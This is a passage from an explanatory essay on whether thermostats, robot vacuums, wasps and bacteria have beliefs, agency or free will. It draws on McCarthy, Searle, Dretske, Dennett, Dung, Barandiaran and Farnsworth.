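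McCarthy's criteria exclude light switches and telephones, which answers Searle's charge that minds would be everywhere. They do not answer his other objection, that whether something has a mind cannot depend on who is looking at it. Otherwise an observer could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. The criteria rule out careless ascriptions, but McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs are mostly about the limits of our knowledge. An engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring can explain everything it does without mentioning beliefs. Searle would say that a person still had beliefs even if an engineer knew every detail of their brain.

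Searle thinks we talk about machines in this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but the only knowledge involved belongs to the people who designed and installed it. The door's intentionality is derived, like that of a thermometer or the written sentence "It is raining", which is about the weather only because people use those words to talk about it. A person's belief that it is raining has original, or "intrinsic", intentionality because it does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Nahas quotes a similar criticism from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought the 1943 paper confused serving a purpose with carrying one out.

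Searle's main argument against the idea that computers can have minds is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. By following the rules, he gives written answers that nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for intentionality.

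The argument does not apply directly to a bimetal thermostat, because the thermostat runs no program. The temperature of the room bends the strip, whereas hamburgers and restaurants need not affect the man who matches symbols for them. Searle considers a robot whose camera and limbs connect it to the world, and replies that a man inside could process symbols from the camera without knowing where they came from. This may show that a connection to the world does not give the man understanding. To decide whether the strip's bending is about the temperature, we also need an account of what makes any state about something. Searle says only that this depends on the brain's causal powers, which other materials might also have.

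### Function, error and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a more exact account, notably in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On his view, an internal state amounts to something like a belief if it meets three requirements:

1. It has the function of indicating that something is so.
2. It can misrepresent, by occurring when that thing is not so.
3. It controls behaviour because of what it indicates.

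Indicating something is not enough by itself. The rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, but indicating it is not their function. If a drought leaves a ring missing, any mistake about the tree's age is made by the person counting the rings, not by the tree.

The thermostat seems to meet the first two requirements. If someone holds a candle under it, the strip bends as if the whole room were hot. McCarthy quotes a warning from the instructions for an electric blanket that its control will "think" the entire room is hot if someone leaves it on a radiator. The strip still accurately indicates its own temperature. It is wrong only because a designer gave it the job of indicating the room's temperature. If a teacher used the same strip to show how metals expand, the candle would cause no error.

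To apply the third requirement, Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. The triggering cause, the room cooling to 19°C, explains why the furnace starts now. The structuring cause explains why the strip's bending starts the furnace rather than, say, ringing a bell. Someone wired the strip to the furnace because they knew that its bending indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain what the thermostat does, but only through the beliefs of the person who wired it.

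A young jay, by contrast, may eat a monarch butterfly and vomit. Afterwards, the sight of the butterfly's orange and black wings puts the jay's brain into a state that makes it turn away. That state came to control the jay's movements because it indicated monarchs and because eating one had made this bird sick, not because an engineer connected it to them. The state can also misrepresent, since the jay may now avoid a harmless butterfly with similar markings. All three requirements are met within the jay's own history, so Dretske would count its state as a simple belief. His account gives a reason for Perry's view, some seventy years earlier, that learning makes the difference.

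A thermostat that learns is a harder case. If the occupants of a house keep turning the heating down when they go out, the thermostat might gradually learn to do this itself whenever its motion sensor detects nobody. The connection between that sensor state and the furnace would then have formed because of what the state indicated in that house, not because the designer fixed it. One could say that the function is still derived, because the designer decided what would count as success for the device, but the jay did not decide what would make it sick either. Dretske's account therefore distinguishes the bimetal thermostat from the jay more clearly than it distinguishes machines from animals.

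Critics also question whether history should matter so much. If an exact duplicate of the jay came into existence by chance this morning, it would avoid the same butterflies through the same brain activity. But it would never have learned anything, so on Dretske's account it would have no beliefs about them. One can accept this result or explain what a system's states are about by how the system is organised now, as Dennett does when he imagines adding senses and abilities to a thermostat.

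### The three conditions for free will

Most of these writers would deny that the thermostat meets List's first condition, intentional agency. Searle would deny that it has any intentional states. Dretske would allow that it represents the temperature in a borrowed sense, but not that it acts on beliefs of its own. Taylor would presumably also deny that it meets the condition, unless someone could show him that it has a desire as well as a belief. The 1943 paper attributes a purpose to the thermostat but leaves open whether it has any mental states. Only McCarthy attributes both beliefs and a goal to it, which is roughly what the condition requires.

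Suppose McCarthy is right that a thermostat has beliefs. To have free will, it must also have alternative possibilities, which List looks for at the level of beliefs and goals, not in the physical details. If the thermostat believes that the room is too cold and has the goal of keeping it OK, it starts the furnace, and nothing at that level leaves another course of action open. The belief that the room is OK doesn't give it alternatives either. The furnace may be on or off while the thermostat has this belief, but the room's earlier temperature determines which, and in both cases the thermostat leaves the furnace as it is. McCarthy would probably also deny that the thermostat has free will, since he connects free will with examining one's options, and his thermostat has no beliefs about what it could do.

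The thermostat meets the causal control condition more easily. If it were not in the "too cold" state, the furnace would not start. If it were in that state but the strip were bent at a slightly different angle, the furnace would still start. Both of List's counterfactuals are therefore true. Searle and Dretske could accept this and say that the state making the difference is a bent piece of metal, not a belief, which returns the dispute to the first condition. List does not credit thermostats with free will, but they do best on causal control, the condition that the sleepwalker fails.

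## Floor-cleaning robots and the adding of complexity step by step

One way to test the claim that people differ from thermostats only in complexity is to take a simple machine, keep adding to it and see what changes. Robot vacuum makers have been doing something like this since 2002, when the American company iRobot began selling the Roomba. The first Roombas moved around a room without a map. Many current robot vacuums draw maps, plan routes and recognise objects on the floor.

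### From random turns to maps

iRobot's (2005) specification for owners who wanted to program the robot themselves lists its sensors. Two bump sensors detect collisions on the left and right, a wall sensor detects a wall alongside, and four cliff sensors detect drops such as the top of a staircase. Each of these gives only a yes-or-no reading. A dirt detector gives a number from 0 to 255, and three more sensors detect whether a wheel has dropped, which happens when someone lifts the robot.

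*Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004) describes iRobot's patented way of combining a few simple movements. The robot can spiral outwards from a spot, follow the edge of a wall or a table leg, or drive straight until it hits something and then turn by a random amount. Its sensors determine which movement it uses. When the dirt detector gives a high reading, the robot spends longer on that patch.

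The robot keeps very little in memory. An earlier version of the application (World Intellectual Property Organization [WIPO], 2002) lists the average distance between bumps, the time and distance travelled so far, and the robot's current movement. Long gaps between bumps suggest a large room, so the robot can roughly estimate how long to keep going. It does not record which parts of the floor it has crossed or how clean they are.

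A robot that moves randomly can still clean a room. In a simplified model where its path is completely random, the robot misses about 37% of the floor (1/e) by the time it has swept an area equal to the floor's, because it goes over some places several times. It misses about 5% after sweeping three times that area, and less than 1% after five times. In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CTO Paolo Pirjanian Talks Present and Future of Robotics*, the interviewer recalls an iRobot representative arguing that several random passes clean better than driving in straight lines.

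To make a map, a robot has to track its position. Even the 2005 model measured how far each wheel had travelled. The wheels are 258 mm apart, so if the right wheel travels 258 mm further than the left, the robot has turned one radian, or about 57 degrees. A program could calculate the robot's position from these turns and distances, but wheels slip on carpet and the errors accumulate. The Roomba 980, released in 2015, uses a camera to recognise places it has already passed and correct its position. In Popular Science's *How iRobot Could Control Your Smart Home And Become Your Butler*, iRobot co-founder Colin Angle describes it building a map as it moves around the home. By 2021, the newest Roomba could remember specific rooms and avoid pet waste, according to the marketing podcast Marketer's Brief (2021). With a map, a robot can plan a route, mark off the areas it has finished and return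 to the rest after recharging.

### Brooks's robots without a central model

VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* traces the early Roomba's simple rules to the research of Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot. In the 1980s, mobile robots usually built a detailed model of their surroundings and planned from it before moving. This was slow, and the plan could fail if someone moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks proposed dropping the central model. His robots ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and each behaviour connected sensors to motors fairly directly. He argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can always sense it again.

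Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drinks cans. One behaviour drove Herbert until it was lined up with a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert carried it off too. No central record in the robot stored the fact that it had found a can, though someone watching might say that Herbert knew it had.

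Brooks's work is a reason not to infer too much from useful behaviour. Cleaning a floor does not show that a robot has any idea of a clean floor. A recent Roomba's map could make it a different kind of system from an early Roomba, even if it cleans no better.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett starts with a thermostat and adds complexity step by step. Half in jest, he is willing to grant the thermostat about six beliefs, such as that the boiler is on, but he argues that they have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. At most, then, it "believes" that some unspecified quantity is too high or too low.

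Dennett next gives the thermostat more ways to learn the temperature. It gets an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more to do. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping around the doors.

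Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being reorganised. A system built to deal with shivering people and fuel bills would be useless for controlling a train. Eventually, Dennett argues, the device's internal states fit only one kind of world, and we can say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Another interpretation is always possible in principle, but nobody could find one in practice. He sees no single point in the series at which real representation begins.

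One could object that a close fit is not the same as aboutness, since a complicated key may fit only one lock but has no beliefs about it. Dennett would answer that the fit has to work in both directions. A key stays the same when someone changes the lock, whereas the enriched thermostat, if moved to a warmer city, would sense the change and enter a new state that suits its new surroundings. This answers the example of the key, but it would not satisfy Searle, who thinks that no amount of fitting produces original intentionality.

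The two generations of Roomba differ in the way Dennett describes. If someone replaced the early robot's dirt detector with a metal detector, the robot could search a beach for coins with almost no change to its program. A later robot with a map of a particular flat is harder to reuse. If its owner carries it to a neighbour's flat, the camera images no longer match the map, and the robot has to find its position again or start a new map.

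Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats in degree, but by so much that understanding how a thermostat works tells us very little about how a person works. This is partly because complexity grows much faster than ability. He estimates that giving a system 10% more inputs, or 10% more freedom in what it can do, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A designer therefore cannot reach human abilities just by adding more of the same parts, and has to find better ways of organising them.

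### Ever-better Roombas and the sorites paradox

Participants in an online discussion of whether a Roomba has beliefs and goals argued about a similar series of gradual improvements. One argued that a Roomba has no concept of failing to achieve its goals. If you hold it in the air, its wheels keep spinning uselessly, and it would not react even if you told it so. Another replied that a designer could add a sensor for the force on the wheels, so that the robot stopped when someone picked it up. This small change would not give the robot beliefs and desires, but since we can imagine a continuous series of ever-better Roombas, the second participant concluded that having beliefs and values must be a matter of degree.

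That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the simplest and the most advanced robots are the same kind of thing. To get from the conclusion to that claim, someone would have to argue as follows.

1. The simplest Roomba has no beliefs.
2. If one robot in the series has no beliefs, a very slightly better one has none either.
3. Therefore no robot in the series has beliefs, however good it is.

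This argument has the form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. It would follow that a million grains are not a heap, which is false. Something must be wrong with the second premise, though philosophers disagree about what. Some think there is a precise number of grains at which a heap begins, but nobody can know it. Others think truth comes in degrees. If each of a thousand small steps is 99.9% true, the losses can add up until a true starting statement leads to a false conclusion.

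The argument also works in reverse. We could start with a person, or with a robot so advanced that everyone agrees it has beliefs, and remove one tiny part at a time. If no single removal takes away the beliefs, the simplest Roomba has them too. Since this reasoning can show equally well that everything in the series has beliefs and that nothing does, it is evidence for neither conclusion. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy gives a reason not to expect a sharp boundary. He thinks concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition that settles every conceivable case destroys them for no good reason.

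None of this proves that the two ends of the series are different. A small sandpile can grow gradually into a large dune, and neither has beliefs. We have to look at what each addition does to find out whether it changes anything important.

### Which additions make a difference

Some additions make a robot more complex but obviously bring it no closer to having a belief about the floor. The 2005 specification, for example, lets an owner store 16 songs of up to 16 notes each in a Roomba. A larger dustbin or a second brush would also add complexity without bringing the robot closer to a belief.

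A map allows a new kind of error. The early Roomba's dirt detector can give a false reading, and the robot can run for too long or not long enough, but it can't be wrong about which parts of the room it has covered, because it keeps no record of them. Suppose someone moves the sofa while a newer robot is charging. The map still shows the sofa in its old place, so the robot plans a route around an obstacle that is no longer there. Its behaviour depends on how it represents a part of the room that it is not sensing. When it reaches the empty space, it can correct the map.

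A map also separates the goal from the means of reaching it. If the hall door is shut, a robot on its way to the kitchen can go through the dining room instead. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason to think this matters. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical or physiological mechanism is common to all of these behaviours and only these. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, so an explanation in terms of goals captures something that a mechanical one leaves out. A thermostat, by contrast, always turns on the heating through the same mechanism. A robot that can take several routes to the kitchen is slightly more like the animal, although an engineer could still explain all of the routes by one route-planning program.

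The ability to detect failure is harder to assess. The real Roomba does not quite fit the story of the robot spinning its wheels in the air, because it has wheel-drop sensors. According to iRobot, when a computer controls the robot in "safe mode", a dropped wheel stops all the motors. In "full mode", the program can keep the wheels turning in mid-air. But a robot that stops when a wheel drops has only detected the dropped wheel, and to detect that it was failing to clean, it would need to compare the state of the floor with the state it was trying to bring about.

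The critic in the online discussion imagined a "superRoomba" that could do this. It would consider whether someone had lifted it up, test the idea with its motion sensors, and look for a way back to the floor. The critic also proposed a general test: playing tricks on the robot that its designers did not expect. If you replace an ordinary Roomba's vacuum with a can of black spray paint, it will paint the floor black. The superRoomba would work out what you had done and still find a way to leave the floor clean. Today's robots can deal with a moved sofa or a shut door because their designers prepared them for such things, so by this test they are much closer to the early Roomba than to the superRoomba.

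People don't always notice that they are failing either. Suppose someone hires you to find misprints in an encyclopaedia and email them in every day, but never reads the emails and never intends to pay. Your work achieves as little as the spinning wheels, but you could become suspicious and investigate, and you would stop if someone told you the truth. The defender of the Roomba replied that a programmer could also make the robot respond to such information. That is true, but the programmer would be adding an ability that the simpler robot lacks, so the difference between you and the simpler robot remains.

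### Pettit's tidying robot

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses a robot to explain what any agent needs, including a group of people acting together. His robot sets fallen objects upright on a table, and he counts it as an agent if it meets three conditions. It must have goals and act to correct things that don't match them. It must form representations of its surroundings that change as the surroundings change and guide what it does. And it must do both reliably across a range of situations, at least under normal conditions. It can still make mistakes, such as misjudging an object's position in poor light or knocking something off the table while trying to stand it up.

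The early Roomba is reliable, since random movement works in almost any room, however the furniture is arranged. It removes dirt only when it happens to drive over it, and it never searches for places it has missed. Its representations are even more limited: a few momentary sensor readings and a rough estimate of the room's size. It is reliable largely because it doesn't depend on a detailed representation of the room that could be wrong.

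A robot with a map comes much closer to Pettit's description. It can return to an area it has missed, and its map tracks changes in the room. It can also fail in the way Pettit describes, because a robot that relies on a camera may lose its place in the dark. But it records only which areas it has covered, not whether they are clean. If it spreads mud across the kitchen and has no sensor to detect the mud, it will mark the kitchen as finished.

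The early Roomba's readings may not be representations at all. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes two approaches to agency in AI. On one, a system represents a goal simply by displaying a certain pattern of behaviour, whereas the other requires real representations inside the system. An early Roomba that leaves the floor clean may satisfy the behavioural approach to some extent, but nothing inside it stands for a clean floor. The newer robot has a better claim on both approaches, because engineers can find the map in its memory and see how it affects the route.

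### Dung's profile of agency

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual definitions of an agent don't help us compare machines. Longin reads Davidson's definition, which requires beliefs and desires, as excluding all of today's machines. Broader definitions, which require only that a system regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to some norm, include almost every AI system and even a single cell. Longin therefore proposes a scale of agency with several levels.

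Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks one scale is not enough and uses five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, the system keeps seeking certain states in different situations, so that attributing goals to it helps to predict what it does. At a higher level, it works out what its possible actions would lead to and how valuable each result would be.
- **Autonomy.** The system starts its own behaviour. A highly autonomous system also learns about the world and develops goals that its designer did not give it.
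- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without a person acting on its behalf.
- **Planning.** The system has learned that some results are worth achieving because they make others possible later.
- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons, which Dung takes to involve beliefs and probably an ability to reflect on one's reasons and accept or reject them. This is narrower than the usual philosophical sense of the word, which is aboutness.

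A robot with the higher level of goal-directedness chooses by calculating expected values. Suppose it has enough charge left to clean one room. It gives a clean kitchen a value of 10 and has a 90% chance of getting there. A clean bedroom is worth 12, but the door is often shut, so the chance is only 50%. The expected values are 9 and 6, so the robot goes to the kitchen. A robot with what Dung calls habitual control would have learned only that turning left in the hall usually brings a reward. If the owner now marks the kitchen as already clean, the robot that calculates goes straight to the bedroom, while the habitual one keeps turning left until it has learned that this no longer brings a reward. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by teaching them to work for a certain food, making the food unattractive, and seeing whether they stop working for it.

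Applied to the two kinds of robot vacuum, Dung's criteria give roughly these results:

| Dimension | Early Roomba | Robot with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it stays longer on dirty patches, but many of its turns are random | Higher: it uses the map to work out where its movements will lead |
| Autonomy | Low: it runs by itself once someone presses a button | Somewhat higher: it learns the layout of the home, but develops no new goals |
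| Efficacy | High, unless it gets stuck | High |
| Planning | None: its designers fixed its responses in advance | Minimal: it learns which rooms it must cross to reach others |
| Intentionality | None | None, although its map resembles a belief in some ways |

The score for goal-directedness matters most, because Dung holds that a system without any goals is not an agent at all. In his example, a robot that selects all its movements at random could move by itself and have large effects on the world, but its movements would serve no purpose. The early Roomba avoids being ruled out as an agent only because it responds to dirt and keeps away from stairs. Its random turns give it many possible paths across the room, but it does not choose between them, so they don't help it meet List's condition of alternative possibilities.

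The robot's map resembles a belief in several ways. Dung adopts an account by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, on which beliefs are separate from motives and can combine with different ones, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence. The robot can use the same map to clean the kitchen, return to its charger or avoid a cable. The map has separate elements for walls, rooms and objects, and the robot updates it when someone moves the furniture. But unlike a person, the robot cannot ask whether it has a good reason to clean the kitchen, or decide that it does not.

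The robot with a map scores at least as high as the early Roomba on every dimension and higher on some, so Dung would say that it has more agency overall. However, someone with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but can move only their eyes, has less efficacy on Dung's account than a robot vacuum and far more ability to plan and act for reasons. Neither has more agency overall, so a single scale of complexity cannot describe how they differ.

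## The digger wasp and the bacterium

Some biologists and philosophers count a bacterium as an agent because it keeps itself alive. They count a robot vacuum as a tool, even though many robot vacuums can draw a map and plan a route and a bacterium can do neither. If they are right, adding parts to a thermostat will not by itself make it an agent. Other writers have treated small living things as machines, and their favourite example is a wasp.

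### The Sphex story

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and leaves it in the burrow as food for her young. When she arrives with the cricket, she puts it down at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, comes out and drags it in. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow again. She repeats the inspection each time someone moves the cricket, on one occasion forty times.

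*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this anecdote became a standard example in cognitive science. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and thought it the opposite of what people feel themselves to be. Dennett used the word in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will, to describe the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. The wasp seemed to act for a reason until someone found a trick that exposed the mechanism, and perhaps a cleverer experimenter could do the same with people.

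Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), a popular book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book adds that an American wasp broke out of the loop, but Wooldridge left this out. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test and published it in 1879, had mixed results himself. Keijzer found these reports of it:

| Observer | Wasp | What the wasps did |
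|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex flavipennis* | In two places, they inspected the burrow every time, in one case forty times. In another, they dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham (1900) | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | She dragged the prey straight in after four to seven repeats |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | They repeated the visit up to twenty times before dragging the prey in |
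| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | They repeated the visit three or four times at most |
| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten dragged the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it and four did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also have a purpose. Some of Teschner's wasps used it to turn round inside the burrow, and had to learn to turn round outside before they could skip it. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck in the entrance. On a steep sandy slope, where caterpillars slide away on their own, one of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar six times. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle, pulled it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned round.

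These results undermine the claim that insects are rigid automata, and with it the argument that people are probably automata underneath too. They do not show that wasps are free, because a robot programmed to skip the inspection after the fifth repeat would also escape the loop, just by counting. Repetition does not prove that a creature lacks agency either. A pilot who has to restart a checklist after every interruption may have a good reason to restart it forty times. But the pilot would eventually suspect that someone was interrupting on purpose, and the experiments do not show that wasps can suspect anything.

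Keijzer suggests that the story survives partly because it suits opposite views. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate insects from human minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. Its appeal may also come from a habit of perception. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally looked alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. The wasp may likewise seem less like an agent because the experimenter controls what she does, though a person can be tricked and still be an agent.

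### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by a process called chemotaxis, which resembles feedback control much more closely than the wasp's behaviour does. Each cell has six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that it rotates like corkscrews. As *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* explains, when the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a fairly straight "run" that lasts about a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second. The cell then sets off in a new direction, which in a thin liquid differs from the old one by 68 degrees on average.

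The cell picks each new direction at random, but it moves towards food on average because its runs last longer when it is heading that way. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if the concentration has risen, it delays the next tumble. Suppose a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. After one run each way, it has gone 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back. If the two tumbles take 0.2 seconds in total, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.7 seconds.

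To make the comparison, the cell needs a short-term memory. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how this works:

1. Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
2. The receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. Lower CheA activity weakens the chemical signal for tumbling, so the cell keeps running.
4. Other enzymes slowly add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity.

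Because the tags change slowly, they still reflect the earlier concentration of food while the receptors respond to the present one. If the concentration stops rising, the tags catch up and the cell tumbles at its normal rate again.

Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. Let *a* be the activity of CheA, *a*₀ its usual level and *m* the number of tags. In a simple model, *m* changes at the rate *k*(*a*₀ − *a*), where *k* is a constant. If food pushes *a* below *a*₀, the cell adds tags, which raise *a* until it equals *a*₀ and *m* stops changing. The concentration of food does not appear in the formula, so the cell returns to the same activity whether food is scarce or plentiful. Real cells only approximate this: Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that the return becomes less exact at higher concentrations.

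The bacterium therefore works much like a thermostat, except that it keeps part of its own chemistry at a set level and has no target for the amount of food around it. It moves towards food because its corrections lag behind the changes it meets. Neither the lag nor the memory requires a living thing. *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017) reproduces a control diagram for bacterial chemotaxis that also serves as a design for a microscopic robot with DNA-based parts. If the bacterium is an agent and the thermostat is not, something other than the control loop must explain the difference.

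### Self-maintenance as a criterion

Philosophers usually start with human intentional action and ask what other things lack. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting there makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency, and asks instead what minimal conditions a simple behaviour must meet to count as agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still be agents. A bacterium could then be an agent even if it has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

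Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), propose three conditions, and argue that anything that meets all three is an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system itself determines what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings.
- **Asymmetry.** The system changes how it interacts with its surroundings, at least some of the time.
- **Normativity.** It does so according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

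A bacterium meets the first condition because its chemical reactions continually rebuild one another and the membrane that encloses them. A thermostat produces no such boundary, and whether the furnace counts as part of it depends on what an engineer finds convenient.

The second condition is harder to state, because an agent and its surroundings always influence each other physically. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who dives from a cliff with someone who falls. The two drops are physically almost the same, but the diver caused hers by using her muscles to change her situation. An agent does not have to supply most of the energy for what it does. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and controls where it goes with only slight movements of its wings.

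Two other cases show why all the conditions are necessary. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they serve no norm of that person's, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the result meets the kitten's need for warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets both of the conditions that these cases fail, because it produces the movement and the movement helps to keep it alive.

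Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some conditions are good or bad for the bacterium whatever an observer wants, because it would fall apart under some of them. A thermostat that let the room freeze would fail the householder, but nothing would have gone wrong for the thermostat. This difference gives a principled reason for the earlier complaint that the thermostat's goal belongs to someone else.

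### A robot that seeks its own charger

A critic could say that a rule about self-maintenance excludes machines by definition. A robot vacuum that drives to its charger when its battery is low is acting to keep itself running, as the bacterium does when it swims towards food. If the vacuum doesn't reach the charger, it stops, whatever its owner would have preferred. If this doesn't count as self-maintenance, the critic may suspect that "self-maintaining" is just another word for "alive".

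The usual reply is that a flat battery does not threaten the robot's existence. The robot can sit under a sofa for a year and work again after someone charges it, because its wheels, casing and chips do not need electricity to stay intact. An active bacterium has to keep rebuilding its own parts. The contrast is imperfect because laboratories can freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it. A defender of the criterion can say that a frozen cell is not acting, and that it has to rebuild itself again as soon as it starts to act.

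The robot also has a small loop like the bacterium's. Driving gets it to the charger, and charging lets it drive, so each process would eventually stop without the other. This nearly meets the formal definition from Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a network of processes that depend on and enable one another. They can answer that the robot's charging rule comes from outside the loop, because a designer chose the battery level at which the robot turns back, and the robot's activity does nothing to produce or maintain that rule. In the bacterium, successful swimming helps the cell make the proteins that control swimming.

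This answer does not exclude every possible machine. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency but not required, and Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their three conditions do not mention being alive. A robot that replaced its own parts with materials it collected, including the parts that controlled the collecting, could qualify as an agent. Present robots fail to qualify because of how they are organised, not because they are made of metal.

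It is less clear why an agent must be at risk of falling apart. A person whose body never needed food or repair could still decide where to live. Barandiaran and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think an agent may also act to preserve its habits or the coherence of its behaviour, even when its survival is not at stake. But the more kinds of self-maintenance they accept, the easier it becomes for a machine to have one. Their criterion explains well how a bacterium can have a standard of its own, but it is less convincing as a requirement for every agent.

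### Farnsworth's conditions for free will

Being an agent in this minimal sense is not the same as having free will, since the bacterium does not weigh its options. Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, combines self-maintenance with conditions about choice:

1. There must be a self that does the determining.
2. More than one option must have some chance of happening.
3. Something inside the system must choose between the options, and not at random.
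4. The system must use a model of itself to predict where each option would lead.
5. It must compare the options by a goal that it generates itself.
6. For "deep" free will, it must choose at two levels or more, so that it can also choose what to want.

The last condition reflects a familiar human case. Someone who wants to drink a whole bottle of whisky may think about the consequences and overcome the desire. If addiction has taken over, the person can still do what they want but can no longer control what they want.

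Farnsworth takes the second condition from List's argument about levels of description, and considers the computing in the third, fourth and fifth fairly easy to automate. One program could list the possible responses, another predict their results, and a third pick the best. The obstacle for robots is the first condition. For Farnsworth, a self is a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist only because the whole does, such as a cell that makes its own components. A Mars rover can work far from any human, but people built its body and programmed its goals. Farnsworth therefore considers it an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated hammer, and suggests that only the rover and its design team together would form a self.

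The bacterium meets the first condition but has trouble with the others. It seeks the highest concentration of food it can find, but it cannot choose how to search, because evolution fixed the settings for running and tumbling. To have free will, it would need to adjust those settings according to a plan of its own, and Farnsworth doubts that a single cell has enough computing power to do this.

Learning matters because it lets an organism build a model of how its actions turn out. In the simplest version, the probability *r* of a response changes by *c* × *r* × (its reward − the average reward), where *c* sets the speed of learning. Suppose an animal turns left and right equally often, and only turning left leads to food, a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.5. If *c* is 0.2, the probability of turning left rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, from 0.50 to 0.55, and it keeps rising as the animal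 gains experience.

Farnsworth concludes that free will does not require consciousness and may extend to fairly simple organisms, as long as they can learn. Deep free will is probably limited to more complex organisms, including most or all vertebrates. Teschner's wasp on the slope might meet the ordinary conditions if she changed her grip because she predicted that the new grip would work, but not if she was just trying different movements.

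The weak point is the requirement for a self-generated goal. Farnsworth accepts that no agent chooses its highest goal, because choosing a goal requires a further goal to guide the choice, and the series has to stop somewhere. Natural selection set the highest goal of animals, including people, so they did not choose it any more than a robot chooses its own. Farnsworth can point out that an organism builds the body that carries its goal, whereas a factory builds the robot's. That difference is real, but someone who cares about control over one's choices may reasonably ask why it matters who built the body.

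### Animal agency and determinism

The philosopher Helen Steward draws the line between animals and everything else, so being alive is not enough. Writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus's distinction between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because under the right conditions it cannot do anything else. Plants have a one-way power to turn sunlight into food. But a person's power to raise an arm is two-way, because the person can also refrain, and Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers too.

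Steward accepts that instinct gives animals their general goals, but thinks the animals often settle the details themselves. Her most striking example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. In an Australian rainforest, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one try and fail to lure its prey from the centre of a web. It disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. Steward says that instinct made *Portia* hunt, but that the spider itself settled how to reach its prey.

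Most incompatibilists think determinism threatens human free will in particular, but Steward thinks it would rule out animal agency altogether. She argues that something is up to an animal only if the animal can make it go one way or another under the same conditions. If determinism were true, those conditions would already have fixed what happened. She therefore rejects both the view that all agency is mechanism and the view that humans are the only exception.

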